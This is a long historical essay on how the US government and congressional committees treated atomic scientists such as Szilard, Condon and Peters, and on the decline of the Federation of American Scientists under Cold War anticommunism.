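In a memo of 1 June 1945, Groves claimed that he had kept Szilard on the payroll "solely for security reasons". Vannevar Bush had used similar reasoning to justify clearing Compton. Groves's claim fits poorly with his own conduct. In 1943 and early 1944 he and Szilard fought over Szilard's patents, and the project stopped paying Szilard, who kept working without pay. Szilard finally signed the patents over in return for his expenses, after a meeting that he compared to facing a man with a bulge in his raincoat pocket that might be a fist or a gun.

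In the Nuclear Museum's *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, from 1965, Groves called Szilard "a distinct menace to our success" because he kept turning Eugene Wigner, a physicist the project badly needed, against the Army and its contractor DuPont. That was a serious management complaint, but it had nothing to do with passing secrets. Prejudice probably played a part too. Lanouette describes Groves's views as anti-Semitic and quotes him telling a reporter in 1946 that Wigner and Fermi, unlike Szilard, were quiet, modest and "not Jewish".

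### The petition

By the spring of 1945 Szilard believed that Germany was beaten and that bombing Japan would start an arms race with the Soviet Union. He tried to reach Roosevelt, but Roosevelt died before he could. He then went to see James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, who thought his ideas naive. In July he turned to his colleagues with a petition to Truman. The first version, dated 3 July and reprinted in *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, asked Truman not to use atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war". It got 59 signatures at the Chicago laboratory, and Szilard then softened it to attract more.

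In the final version of *A Petition to the President of the United States*, dated 17 July, Szilard (1945) argued that scientists had agreed to work on atomic bombs because Germany might attack America with them, and that this danger had passed. He wrote that atomic attacks on Japan might well be effective, but could not be justified unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Even then, Truman should weigh the moral responsibility before deciding. He warned that the first country to use the bomb might open "an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale", and that if America ignored its duty of restraint, it would find it harder to bring the weapon under control afterwards.

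Seventy people signed, including Szilard, Wigner, junior chemists, a technician and one of the laboratory's assistant directors. Lanouette counts 155 signers in all, including those at Oak Ridge.

A counter-petition at Oak Ridge argued that soldiers risking their lives were entitled to any weapon that would shorten the war. Its drafters also complained that Szilard had endangered the project's security by circulating his petition. Lanouette says that Edward Teller asked Oppenheimer for permission to pass the petition around at Los Alamos, and that Oppenheimer refused because he thought policy was not the scientists' responsibility.

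Szilard told his colleagues that Germans who protested against their government's crimes would have risked their lives, whereas the signers risked only the displeasure of the people in charge. He agreed to send the petition through Army channels, and it went to the War Department on 24 July. According to the Nuclear Museum's note to *Szilard Petition*, neither Truman nor the Secretary of War saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August. The Army also polled scientists at Chicago, and 83 per cent chose some form of demonstration over immediate full use, though the petition had not asked for one. The poll had no effect either. The delay to the petition probably did not change the outcome, since the government's advisers had recommended on 1 June that the bomb be used without warning, and Byrnes had rejected Szilard's case in person.

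After Hiroshima, Szilard tried to publish the petition. On 11 August he told the Army that he would treat it as unclassified unless the Army objected within two days. The Army at first went along with this, and he sent the text to the journal *Science*. Then the Manhattan Project's officers classified the petition as secret and warned him that releasing it would break his contract with the University of Chicago.

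The petition contained no technical information. The officers defined "secret" to include anything that might injure the prestige of a government activity, which went far beyond the Espionage Act. In a draft letter to the university's chancellor, Szilard offered to show restraint voluntarily but refused to be coerced. He pointed out that he had opposed even the government's official technical account of the project because it gave too much away. By June 1946 the War Department seemed willing to let the signers decide whether to publish, but Lanouette says the government did not declassify the text until 1961 and it appeared in print in 1963.

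Two undated lists in the Army's files divide the signers of Szilard's petition into "Important" and "Not Important" and give the dates when many of them left the project. Dannen, who annotated the petition, concludes that officials drew up the lists to retaliate. That is plausible, but the lists do not show that anyone lost a job for signing, and most of the staff would have left after the war anyway.

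### Groves asks Lord Cherwell

On 4 July 1945, while scientists were still signing the first version of Szilard's petition, Groves wrote to Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser. Cherwell had employed Szilard at Oxford from 1935 to 1938 and had talked with him in Washington in May 1943. Groves asked what they had discussed, adding that Szilard had not shown "wholehearted cooperation in the maintenance of security" and that he was collecting the facts to prevent "any unjustified action". *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* (Dannen, 1995) reproduces the exchange and explains that if Szilard had mentioned anything secret, Groves could have charged him under the Espionage Act.

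Cherwell answered on 12 July. He remembered Szilard as mainly worried about how to prevent an arms race, and had not taken him very seriously. He was no help to Groves on secrecy, because he described Szilard's security as "good to the point of brusqueness". When Cherwell had asked about a point arising from their work at Oxford, Szilard replied that he was not free to discuss it because he now worked for the American government.

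Judging by the date, the petition probably prompted Groves to write, but he already suspected Szilard. He had wanted to intern him in 1942 and had denounced him in the memo of 1 June. In July, however, Szilard was organising other people, and Groves had begun looking for an offence to charge him with.

### The accusation of 1994

Szilard died in 1964. Thirty years later Pavel Sudoplatov, a former senior Soviet intelligence officer, published *Special Tasks*, written with Jerrold and Leona Schecter. He claimed that Oppenheimer, Fermi and Szilard had supplied the most vital information for the first Soviet bomb, and that Niels Bohr had encouraged them to share secrets. Scientists were outraged, and Les Aspin, who chaired the president's advisory board on foreign intelligence, asked the FBI to review its files.

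The FBI's director, Louis Freeh, replied to Aspin on 1 May 1995 that the bureau had no "credible evidence" that any of the four had spied for a foreign power, and that it held classified information indicating they had not (Los Angeles Times, *FBI Clears Top Physicists of Passing A-Bomb Secrets*). Aspin said this information included lists of people who had helped the Soviets get atomic secrets, and that none of the four was on them. The lists stayed secret, so outsiders could not check his account, and Jerrold Schecter asked for their release.

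Sudoplatov counted Szilard among the scientists designing the bomb at Los Alamos, but according to Byers, Szilard never received clearance to go there.

### Out of atomic work

Groves could not prosecute Szilard, but after the war he privately told his deputy, Colonel Kenneth Nichols, not to renew Szilard's contract, which lapsed in the spring of 1946. Szilard also wanted to work on peaceful uses of atomic energy at Argonne, the new national laboratory near Chicago, but he did not get a post. The Department of Energy attributes this largely to Groves's continuing influence. A few months earlier Szilard had infuriated Groves by helping to defeat the May-Johnson bill. But Groves had wanted him out since 1942, so revenge for the bill can only have been part of his motive.

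Szilard's employer excluded him by letting his contract run out, which was harder to fight than a loyalty charge because there was no accusation to answer. The AEC's hearing rules were still years away and would not have helped him.

Szilard turned to biology in 1946, when the University of Chicago made him a professor of biophysics. He had nearly become a biologist in London in 1933, just before he thought of the chain reaction, so Groves did not drive him into a field he disliked. He did well in biology, and François Jacob and Jacques Monod, who won a Nobel Prize in 1965 for work on how cells control their enzymes, credited him with a key idea.

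### The letter to Stalin

The university post also left him free to speak. By late 1947 Szilard feared that Americans were coming to see war with Russia as inevitable, and he wanted to write to Stalin. The Logan Act of 1799, however, forbids private citizens to deal with a foreign government over its disputes with the United States without permission. On 25 October Szilard sent the Attorney General the text of his letter. He suggested that it might fall outside the Act because it addressed no specific dispute, but he formally requested permission in case the Act applied.

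Szilard didn't get permission to send the letter, so he published it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that December. This sent Stalin the same message by a route the Logan Act did not obviously cover. *To Stalin* proposed that Stalin speak to the American people by radio, perhaps once a month, and let the American president address the Russians as often. It also proposed that Stalin set out, over time, a complete postwar settlement, which the two governments could then adjust by trading one point for another. Szilard thought that if Americans saw a workable alternative, they would make their own government change course.

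Szilard admitted that the chance of Stalin listening might be less than one in a thousand, and that writing to him carried "some personal risk" for an American scientist. The *Bulletin*'s editor warned in the same issue that people might accuse Szilard of pro-Soviet leanings, or at least of great naivety. The charge of naivety was fair, because the plan depended on Stalin wanting a general settlement and letting an American president speak freely to the Soviet people, and nothing in the Soviet government's conduct suggested that he would do either.

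### What it cost him

After 1946 Szilard kept his salary and his public platform. On 26 February 1950, three weeks after the arrest of Klaus Fuchs, he discussed the hydrogen bomb on national radio with three other scientists. *The Facts About the Hydrogen Bomb* (Bethe, Brown and colleagues, 1950), printed in the *Bulletin*, is the text of that broadcast. In 1957 he attended the first of the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met to discuss arms control. In October 1960 he spent about two hours talking privately with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in New York, thirteen years after he had failed to get permission to write to Stalin.

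Szilard lost the chance to influence decisions before the government made them. He had no part in the GAC's secret debate on the hydrogen bomb in October 1949, and his broadcast came nearly four weeks after Truman had ordered the work to go ahead. It is less clear that he lost this influence because he spoke out. Groves had kept him away from Los Alamos from the start, when he was still complaining only internally about how the Army ran the project. Oppenheimer, who had the access Szilard lacked, also failed to stop the hydrogen bomb.

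Szilard thought private influence mattered. At a planning meeting after the first Pugwash conference, Bertrand Russell wanted to turn Pugwash into a public movement, and Szilard helped persuade the others to keep the talks off the record. In 1961 he moved into a Washington hotel to lobby the Kennedy administration, where he knew the president's science adviser. He held his meetings at a desk in the hotel lobby.

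In 1962 Szilard founded the Council to Abolish War, which soon became the Council for a Livable World. He reasoned that arms control required treaties, which needed Senate approval. Since every state has two senators, a campaign donation had the most effect in a state with few people. The Council recommended candidates to its members, collected their cheques and delivered them together. Its first success was George McGovern, who won a Senate seat in South Dakota that year with about $60,000 in help from the Council.

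## What happened to the Federation of American Scientists?

Szilard could speak freely because he had a university post and no clearance left to lose, but many members of the Federation of American Scientists worked at places such as Oak Ridge and the National Bureau of Standards, where they could lose their jobs over an investigator's report on their politics. In the autumn of 1945 the Federation had led the campaign that defeated the May-Johnson bill. Four years later the committees that raised money and educated the public for the movement had closed, and some of the Federation's chapters had stopped work. Historians blame anticommunism for part of this decline but disagree about how much.

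### What was in the files

In the summer of 1946 HUAC's chief counsel, Ernie Adamson, wrote a report on the scientists' societies at Oak Ridge, and Representative J. Parnell Thomas read all of it aloud in the House. According to Drueding, Adamson complained that these scientists wanted some form of world government, supported international civilian control of atomic materials, opposed Army supervision and intended to keep communicating with people abroad. All of this was true, but Adamson was objecting to the movement's political program, not to espionage.

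That year the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, sent the White House a similar story, an informant's account of "an enormous Soviet Espionage Ring" in Washington whose supposed members included Dean Acheson and the physicist Edward Condon. The informant had concluded that the Senate committee working on the McMahon bill, which the Federation was campaigning for, was a scheme to pass atomic information to the Soviet Union.

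The FBI also kept a file on the Federation. Wang cites a memorandum in it from D. M. Ladd, a senior FBI official, to Hoover, dated 24 September 1946, with a comment by Hoover in the margin. She and other researchers later obtained the file under the Freedom of Information Act, and the Federation of American Scientists' *The Early FAS and the FBI* describes its contents. People sent the FBI reports on Federation meetings. Censors deleted their names before releasing the papers, so nobody can tell whether they were members or outsiders. Either way, the meetings were easy to report on because the Federation never tried to keep its business secret.

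The Navy investigated the Federation too. The head of the San Francisco branch of the Office of Naval Research, which paid for much university physics in those years, sent one of the Navy's own scientists to join the local chapter and find out what he could. The scientist went reluctantly and wrote a report. Hoover evidently objected to the Navy doing the FBI's job, since the next letter in the file is from Admiral Inglis, the head of naval intelligence, trying to calm him down.

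A question from the chemist Willard Libby could have done more harm. Libby, an AEC commissioner, told the FBI that he had been reading the Federation's newsletter and that "on several items concerning Atomic Energy, the organization opposed the U.S. Government". He asked whether the Attorney General had ever considered putting the Federation on his list of subversive organisations. Libby joined the commission in October 1954, so he probably asked this after Oppenheimer's hearing. A listing would have put derogatory information in every member's file.

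In outlining a reply, the FBI noted that it had investigated the Federation and found no sign that Communists controlled it or that it favoured their policies. The Attorney General never listed the Federation. But the FBI kept its finding in a secret file, so members facing a security board could not use it, and a scientist could still suffer for supporting the movement's causes. In January 1950 John Mauchly, who helped design the early electronic computer ENIAC, lost his clearance. According to Drueding, this was because someone claimed to have seen his name on a petition for civilian control of atomic energy, which had been the law since 1946.

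### The education committee

The scientists set up the National Committee for Atomic Information in 1945 to explain atomic energy to the public in plain language through the press, radio and visiting speakers. The Library of Congress, which holds the committee's papers, lists among its cooperating organisations the Federal Council of Churches, the League of Women Voters and the country's two big labour federations. These groups gave the scientists a much larger audience than they could reach alone, and also brought in many people whom the Federation's leaders did not know.

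By the summer of 1946 some of those leaders thought that Daniel Melcher, the committee's head, wrote in line with Communist policy. In early July Melcher protested that he was a victim of red-baiting. On 18 July, just after Thomas's attack in the House, the Federation's chairman, William Higinbotham, wrote to his colleagues that he feared FBI surveillance and the possible destruction of both organisations.

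Eight days later two people from the Federation visited the Attorney General, Tom Clark. According to an informer's report, one of them said he was afraid that Communists were getting positions in his organisation in order to take it over. Clark offered to check any names they gave him and tell them the results in confidence. The released copy of the report omits the visitors' names, but Wang thinks they were Higinbotham and his colleague Joseph Rush.

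The Federation apparently never sent Clark any names, but two days after the meeting the committee's leaders fired Melcher. They said publicly that they needed someone with higher qualifications and "a bigger name". Drueding concludes from the FBI documents that they wanted to remove any possible Communist influence, and the timing supports her conclusion. Thirteen of the fourteen staff resigned. Condon then left the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, a fund-raising group chaired by Einstein, saying he did not want to seem to approve or disapprove of the dismissal.

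Higinbotham had reason to worry, since Congress was still voting on the McMahon bill that month and Thomas was using the scientists' politics to attack it. But the firing deprived the movement of a capable organiser. That spring Melcher and a professional fundraiser, Harold Oram, had gone to Princeton to see Einstein, and their meeting led to the Emergency Committee. Its first appeal raised nearly $100,000.

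The FBI kept watching the committee after Melcher's removal. One informer reported that scientists connected with it at the National Bureau of Standards expressed opinions "at least on the fringe of pinkishness". While the committee was looking for Communists among its staff, its treasurer, a Jesuit priest named Edward Conway, was spying on it for the FBI, according to Rosswurm's *The FBI and the Catholic Church, 1935-1962*.

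### Money and members

The Federation was nearly broke by then. It spent $23,368 between January and August 1946, and by September it owed $10,000. Last-minute donations from members kept it going. Einstein's committee had plenty of money but could not give it to the Federation, which lobbied Congress, because a tax-exempt body could fund education but not lobbying. Some leaders wanted the Federation to seek the same tax status. The local associations refused, since they would have had to stop lobbying for bills and start presenting both sides of every question. In December 1946 the Federation instead created a separate educational association, which started with $13,600 from Einstein's committee.

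This made much of the movement dependent on one small group of famous men, and by 1948 they no longer agreed on what to ask the public for. Some wanted a world government, while others still trusted the United Nations to work. The Nobel-winning chemist Harold Urey leaned towards an alliance of countries that would give up some sovereignty to defend themselves against totalitarian states. Only eight of the committee's twelve members signed the statement it issued that April. About 15,000 Americans had given the committee money, but Oram advised that it could not decently ask for more without a position to present, and it stopped its fundraising appeals in June. The educational association and the National Committee for Atomic Information both closed.

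The Federation survived, though its income was probably modest. The *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1949) of 11 October set dues at $5 a year for people who belonged directly to the national body and not to a chapter. If all of the Federation's nearly 2,500 members had paid that much, the office would have received $12,500, about a third of its 1946 spending rate. The same issue opened a membership drive, inviting scientists who had moved away from active chapters, or whose chapters had suspended work, to join the national body directly.

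The drive did not restore the Federation to its old size. The encyclopedia entry *Federation of American Scientists* puts the Federation's lowest point in 1969, when it had a mostly volunteer staff and a budget of about $7,000. Prices had nearly doubled since 1946, so in real terms this was roughly a tenth of what it had spent in its first year. It recovered in the 1970s under a new president, Jeremy Stone.

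### Helping the accused

Security clearances gave the remaining members a cause they could agree on. Some scientists were refused clearance without explanation, and others waited months for a decision. John and Hildred Blewett, married physicists with jobs lined up at the Brookhaven laboratory on Long Island, waited seven months before the AEC refused to clear them. It did let them do unclassified work there.

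Only the government knew how common such cases were, so the Federation sent scientists around the country a questionnaire asking what problems they had had with clearances and how much classified work they did. Many officials thought the second question broke the security laws, because the answers would show who was doing secret work, and they wrote to one another about what to do. Their worry was partly justified, since a list of the physicists who spent most of their time on weapons would have helped a Soviet recruiter choose whom to approach. Leaving out names would have removed most of that risk. But the Federation could not prove that the clearance system was slow and arbitrary without collecting facts that officials considered sensitive.

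In the autumn of 1948 the Federation set up a Scientists' Committee on Loyalty Problems in Princeton. HUAC had attacked Condon that March, and the Federation called his treatment an "outrageous" example of unfair procedure. It promised to fight "unsubstantiated public defamation" and to seek full and fair hearings for accused scientists, according to *Shapley to Serve as Sponsor for* (1948), a notice in the Harvard Crimson. The committee would also advise individuals under investigation, according to *Loyalty* (1948) in Physics Today. Its members included Einstein, Higinbotham and the physicist David Bohm, whom HUAC called in for questioning the following summer.

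In 1949 the committee's chairman, the astronomer Lyman Spitzer, published advice in Physics Today for scientists whom investigators asked about a colleague. He urged them to put their information in a signed statement and to say that they would testify if necessary. The committee could not make the FBI name its informants, but if enough scientists followed this advice, fewer informants would be anonymous, and accused colleagues could see what they had said and question them about it. The reform needed no change in the law, but it assumed that scientists would keep answering questions about one another's loyalty.

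By the summer of 1953 a new committee in New Haven, Connecticut, had taken over. It kept a file of current regulations and gave informal advice, but its aims were narrower. Physics Today's *Loyalty and Security* (1953) reported that the committee would study security programs "as they affect individual scientists" and leave their effect on civil liberties and democracy to other groups. It also refused to judge the merits of individual cases. This was prudent, since the committee could not read the FBI's reports and would have lost its credibility if it had vouched for someone who turned out to be a spy, but it also meant that the committee could not have called Condon's treatment outrageous.

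Even so, the Federation's narrow interest in procedure could lead to blunt public statements. In late 1953 Senator McCarthy claimed to have found espionage at the Army's laboratories at Fort Monmouth, New Jersey. John Phelps, a Yale instructor on the Federation's committee there, studied the cases for two months and said in April 1954 that McCarthy had "no foundation at all" for his headlines, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Yale Man Claims Monmouth Case Handled Unfairly*. The Army had suspended 21 employees, and another 24 had lost their clearance but stayed at work in what Phelps described as a "so-called leper colony".

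### The public fight of 1949

The Federation also fought in public, especially over the AEC's fellowships for young scientists. In May 1949 the public learned that the AEC was paying for the studies of Hans Freistadt, an avowed Communist doing unclassified work at the University of North Carolina. The National Research Council, which chose the fellows, had picked him on academic merit without asking about his politics. David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, at first defended the award. Within weeks he accepted a loyalty oath and a non-Communist affidavit for every fellow, and Freistadt lost both his fellowship and his part-time teaching job.

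On 31 May the Federation came out against oaths, affidavits and investigations for anyone doing non-secret work. Senator Joseph O'Mahoney then went further than the AEC by proposing an amendment to the agency's funding bill. It would let the Attorney General, after an FBI investigation, bar any fellow he had reasonable grounds to think disloyal. The fellow would have no hearing and might not know that anyone had raised a doubt.

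The Federation of American Scientists' *Supplement to FAS Newsletter* (1949) set out members' different reasons for opposing the amendment. Some thought the government should not ask fellows about politics at all. Others did not want public money to educate subversives, but thought that finding them would cost too much and spread political policing. A third group objected mainly to the lack of a hearing.

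In July the Federation called a meeting on the amendment, after which it and fourteen other national organisations signed a letter to O'Mahoney. They argued that if federal support gave the government the right to investigate a student's politics, the same reasoning would apply to all public funding of science and education. They made this argument about political freedom openly, more than two years after Truman's loyalty order.

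The scientists failed to stop the amendment. Senators privately told the Federation of American Scientists that it was undesirable but that they had to give an ill-informed public something, and it was law by October. Scientists did better in the fight over the bill to create the National Science Foundation. The Federation reported to its members that the president of the National Academy of Sciences had warned that FBI checks would teach applicants "habits of caution, reticence" and suspicion. The act that Truman signed in May 1950 required an oath and an affidavit from the foundation's fellows but no routine FBI investigation. It may have helped that the Academy, a far more conservative body than the Federation, made the same case.

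### Wang's argument and its rivals

Wang's *American Science in an Age of Anxiety* (1999) argues that anticommunism did much to change the scientists' politics. In Physics World's summary of her argument, the Federation succeeded in 1945 and 1946 because it organised public support and insisted on its right to be heard. As the pressure grew, scientists and their organisations retreated from public positions and negotiated privately for limited goals. This seemed at first to soften the purge, but over the years it deprived them of any real influence on science and security policy. Most scientists under suspicion also defended themselves by proclaiming their loyalty, and so tacitly accepted the government's right to ask about it.

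Procedural gains included the AEC's hearing rules of 1948 and their extension to first-time applicants in 1950. The Federation of American Scientists claims credit only for making recommendations, many of which officials eventually accepted. It is hard to say how much its lobbying achieved, because Lilienthal disliked security proceedings and might have made some of these changes anyway. The gains also depended on officials following the rules, which they did not always do in Oppenheimer's case.

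According to Drueding, the historian Alice Kimball Smith, who published an early history of the movement in 1965, gave a less dramatic explanation. The United Nations negotiations were hopeless, and the Cold War proved more bearable than the scientists had feared, so they went back to their laboratories. Others became government advisers and could influence policy from there.

The dates support Smith's explanation of why the movement shrank. The Federation was in debt by September 1946, a month after the McMahon Act gave it most of what it had campaigned for at home and six months before Truman's loyalty order. The young physicists who had staffed its office were leaving for university jobs. The larger loss of money came in 1948, when Einstein's committee could not agree on what should replace the failed plan for international control. Fear of HUAC isn't needed to explain either episode,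 though some of those involved were surely afraid.

The Soviet bomb came too late to have started the decline. The newsletter that mentioned suspended chapters appeared 18 days after Truman announced the Soviet test. But the test made it harder for the Federation to recover, because the American offer had been to give up a monopoly that no longer existed. The 30 November issue of the *F.A.S. Newsletter* reported that a committee at the Brookhaven chapter still thought the Acheson-Lilienthal plan sound, but wanted the United States to stop presenting its proposals on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. The October issue had asked whether members were ready to recommend specific concessions to the Soviet Union, and whether Congress would make any amid "anti-Communist hysteria". The rival explanations overlap here, because the scientists had lost their best proposal and the political climate made it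 risky to suggest a new one.

Wang's account explains the Federation's behaviour better than it explains the size of its membership. Fear of being called Communist prompted the visit to Clark in 1946 and probably Melcher's dismissal the same year. It may also explain why the loyalty committee of 1953 avoided civil liberties, which the Federation had defended openly in 1949. Some of the caution had other causes. In May 1947 Oppenheimer told Higinbotham that the Federation would be useful only if its members stopped acting as "prophets of doom" and became specialised advisers. He had disliked the campaigners' methods since 1945, before anyone was investigating them for campaigning. A year after Oppenheimer's remark, members of the Federation's educational association proposed sorting its public statements into scientific facts, disputed matters and personal opinions, and labelling the last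 two.

It is harder to tell whether public campaigning would have kept the scientists' influence. It worked in 1945 against a single bill that the Army tried to rush through Congress. But no campaign in America could have persuaded the Soviets to accept inspection, and the campaign against the O'Mahoney amendment failed. The best evidence for Wang's view also comes from that campaign. The Federation admitted in its newsletter that when Lilienthal first defended Freistadt's fellowship, he had "little or no immediate support from scientists". Newspapers and senators had been attacking the AEC for about two weeks by the time the Federation issued its statement at the end of May.

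## Which scientists were attacked in public, and for what?

Most scientists who had trouble with the loyalty system had it in private, through a letter of charges or a clearance that never arrived. A smaller number had to defend themselves in the newspapers and before committees of Congress. The first prominent one was Edward Condon, who ran the National Bureau of Standards, the federal laboratory for physical measurement, and had helped write the law that put atomic energy under civilian control. He spent more than six years defending himself, though nobody ever produced evidence that he was a Communist or had leaked a secret.

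### Edward Condon

Condon became known for his work in quantum mechanics in the 1920s and later directed research at the electrical company Westinghouse. In 1943 he went to Los Alamos as Oppenheimer's deputy, quarrelled with General Groves over security rules and living conditions, and resigned after six weeks. In 1945 he was about to attend a scientific anniversary in Moscow when Manhattan Project security officers revoked his passport, though they did not question his loyalty. That autumn he and Szilard led much of the scientists' campaign against the May-Johnson bill, and he became technical adviser to the Senate committee that produced the McMahon Act. Wang (2001), in *Edward Condon and the Cold War Politics of Loyalty*, places him somewhat to the left of New Deal liberalism. Like the other campaigners, he thought secrecy was futile, and he expected it to damage relations between countries.

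Representative J. Parnell Thomas opposed the McMahon bill, and in the 1946 House debate he used the passport affair to suggest that its supporters were unreliable. In 1947 he became chairman of HUAC, which most congressmen then regarded with distaste. That March he gave a Washington newspaper material about Condon, and in June he attacked Condon in a magazine for belonging to the American-Soviet Science Society, which exchanged openly available research. Representative Chet Holifield of California answered the newspaper's charges point by point on the House floor in July, and the matter seemed to be over.

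On 1 March 1948 Thomas issued a HUAC report from his sickbed that called Condon "one of the weakest links in our atomic security". HUAC pointed out that his AEC clearance was still pending, but the delay was due to a backlog at the AEC. It also listed his foreign acquaintances and quoted a 1946 speech in which he had called for scientific cooperation with the Soviet Union. It did not accuse him of breaking any law, and Condon complained privately that this made the charge impossible to answer. He said he could deny having a wart on his nose, but if someone called him one of the ugliest men in town, he could only argue that he was really quite pretty.

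HUAC's most alarming charge against Condon came from a confidential letter that J. Edgar Hoover had sent to Secretary of Commerce Averell Harriman in May 1947. HUAC had obtained excerpts and quoted Hoover's statement that Condon had been in contact with a person "alleged, by a self-confessed Soviet espionage agent, to have engaged in espionage". It left out the next sentence, in which Hoover wrote that there was no evidence linking their contacts to the person's espionage. Someone, apparently in the Commerce Department, gave the missing sentence to the press. The department announced that its loyalty board had cleared Condon on 24 February, a week before HUAC's report came out.

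HUAC then demanded the whole letter. In mid-March Truman forbade departments to give loyalty files to Congress, arguing that disclosure would violate employees' rights and hamper the FBI. The House ordered him to hand over Condon's file, and the Republican Party's chairman raised the possibility of impeachment. Truman's refusal did not help Condon, because Thomas, who had never given him a hearing, could now blame the delay on the president. Condon himself asked for the letter's release in May, but Truman still withheld it.

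Condon thought the newspapers did more damage than the report. In an interview quoted in the American Institute of Physics' *History Newsletter* (2025), he recalled that HUAC kept postponing his hearing by a couple of weeks, and that the papers repeated the phrase about the weakest link each time they reported a postponement.

Thomas had other reasons to attack Condon besides the McMahon Act. He was asking the House for $200,000, twice HUAC's previous budget, and Time remarked that he knew what a good headline could do at appropriation time. The House approved the money by a large majority. It was also an election year, and Condon worked for a Democratic president who looked weak. HUAC could do little about civilian control itself, because the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy jealously guarded that subject.

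### How scientists defended him

The American Physical Society issued a statement of support within four days. On 12 April the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, Einstein's group, held a dinner for Condon that about 150 scientists endorsed, including nine Nobel Prize winners. Conservative bodies moved more slowly. Members of the National Academy of Sciences drafted a statement on 26 March, reproduced in World History Commons' *National Academy of Sciences objects to political persecution of Condon, 1948*, in which they objected to HUAC presenting a man as guilty before he could reply. They declined to judge the accusations because they did not have the full evidence, but warned that such treatment might put good scientists off working for the government.

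A committee of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which is separate from the National Academy of Sciences, was willing to judge the charges against Edward Condon. The physicists Percy Bridgman and John Slater and the Harvard law professor Edmund Morgan reviewed the published record and found insinuation but no valid evidence of disloyalty. They noted that the foreign diplomat HUAC discussed most was a fellow physicist serving on the UN's atomic energy commission, and that the Rockefeller Foundation sponsored the American-Soviet Science Society. World History Commons' *AAAS Defends Edward Condon from HUAC, 1948* reproduces their statement with a covering letter from eight scientists, including the physicist I. I. Rabi. The eight sent the statement to the National Academy's members because the Academy had circulated HUAC's report in full without rebuttal.

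That summer the AEC cleared Condon, saying it had "no question whatever" about his loyalty. In September Truman appeared on stage with him and denounced smears against scientists. Two HUAC members lost their seats in November. Thomas kept his, but prosecutors soon charged him with padding his payroll, and he spent nine months in federal prison.

### Why clearing him did not end it

None of these verdicts was final. In 1951 Truman's stricter loyalty standard required the Commerce Department to review Condon again, and in April Representative Richard Vail, a HUAC member, revived the old charges. Condon resigned in August, partly because of the pressure and partly for a well-paid job at Corning Glass Works.

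HUAC questioned Condon in September 1952, four and a half years after its report on him and two months before an election. Vail had promised "additional and shocking material", but the six hours of questions were mostly about the 1948 allegations. Condon answered all of them, and nothing new emerged. Vail advertised the investigation in his campaign literature.

In June 1954 the Navy cleared Condon for a secret project at Corning. The Washington Post reported this in October, and the Secretary of the Navy then revoked the clearance. Vice President Richard Nixon, who was campaigning in Montana, publicly took credit, though the secretary later denied that Nixon had been involved. Condon asked for another review, noting that four boards had already cleared him, but gave up in December, unwilling to face "a potentially indefinite series of reviews and re-reviews".

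Universities were wary of Condon too. New York University offered him the chair of its physics department in 1955, then withdrew the offer amid rumours that it would lose federal money. Thomas Gates, a University of Pennsylvania trustee and the new Secretary of the Navy, blocked a permanent post for him there. Condon found one in 1956 at Washington University in St Louis, where Arthur Compton had regularly hired people in his situation.

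Condon never went long without work, but his former student Frederick Seitz thought the ordeal had changed him and that he was never again quite as cheerful or carefree. Scientists with less standing lost much more than Condon did.

### Bernard Peters, 1949

Condon had a large house on the Bureau's grounds, where he put up younger scientists whom HUAC had called to Washington. One of his guests was Bernard Peters, a former student of Oppenheimer's who taught at the University of Rochester. The Nazis had held Peters, a Jewish anti-Nazi activist, in the Dachau concentration camp for some months before he escaped to America.

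In June 1949 HUAC questioned Oppenheimer in a closed session. Its members asked whether he stood by remarks he had made about his students to a wartime security officer, including that Peters was a "crazy person" and "truly dangerous". He said he did, and added that Peters had belonged to the Communist Party in Germany and had complained that American Communists were ineffectual. Peters testified the next day, also in private, and denied ever having been a Party member in either country.

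Someone leaked Oppenheimer's testimony to a Rochester newspaper. Peters was afraid of losing his job, and about two weeks later he talked to Condon and other friends at a conference in Colorado. Condon wrote Oppenheimer a furious letter from the conference. He asked how Oppenheimer could talk this way about a man he knew to be a good citizen, and whether he was foolish enough to think he could "buy immunity" for himself "by turning informer". He warned that if HUAC ever published Oppenheimer's own file, it would make the earlier revelations look tame.

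Others pressed Oppenheimer more gently. The physicists Hans Bethe and Victor Weisskopf wrote to him, and Peters and Oppenheimer's brother Frank confronted him in person. Robert Marshak, a physicist at Rochester, recalled that the university's conservative president, Alan Valentine, demanded evidence and threatened to sue unless Oppenheimer produced it or retracted. Marshak gave this account 21 years later, and it appears in the American Institute of Physics' *Oppenheimer–Condon–Peters* (2025).

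Oppenheimer's letter appeared in the Rochester *Democrat and Chronicle* on 6 July. He vouched for Peters's loyalty and wrote that radical opinions, however freely expressed, did not disqualify anyone from science or teaching. He still said that Peters had "participated in the Communist movement in Germany", though he acknowledged that Peters denied being a member. He did not mention that Peters's politics in those years had consisted of resisting Hitler. The letter was only a partial retraction, and in 1954 the officials judging Oppenheimer used it against him.

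Rochester kept Peters and soon promoted him, but the State Department made it hard for him to travel abroad, as his cosmic-ray research required. In 1951 he took a post in India, later gave up his American citizenship, and ended his career in Denmark. He had not been a leading campaigner against the bomb. His trouble came from what a respected adviser had told a security officer during the war and later felt obliged to repeat.

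### Frank Oppenheimer, David Bohm and the Berkeley students

HUAC was interested in Peters mainly because of Joseph Weinberg, another former Berkeley student. During the war the FBI had illegally recorded the conversations of Steve Nelson, a Communist Party official, and believed it had heard Weinberg pass on details of secret research. In 1949 HUAC publicly identified Weinberg as "Scientist X", the supposed spy it had been publicizing since the previous autumn, and the University of Minnesota let him go. Prosecutors could not use the illegal recording, so they charged him with perjury instead, and a jury acquitted him. Weinberg's was the one case in which HUAC had a serious suspicion, and it called his friends to testify in the hope of proving it.

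Frank Oppenheimer, who also taught at Minnesota, told HUAC in June 1949 that he had been a Communist Party member from 1937 to 1941. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *HUAC and the Manhattan Project* (2016), he lost his post within an hour of the hearing. He had publicly denied having been a member two years earlier, so the university could say he had misled it. He ranched cattle in Colorado and did not teach at a university again for ten years.

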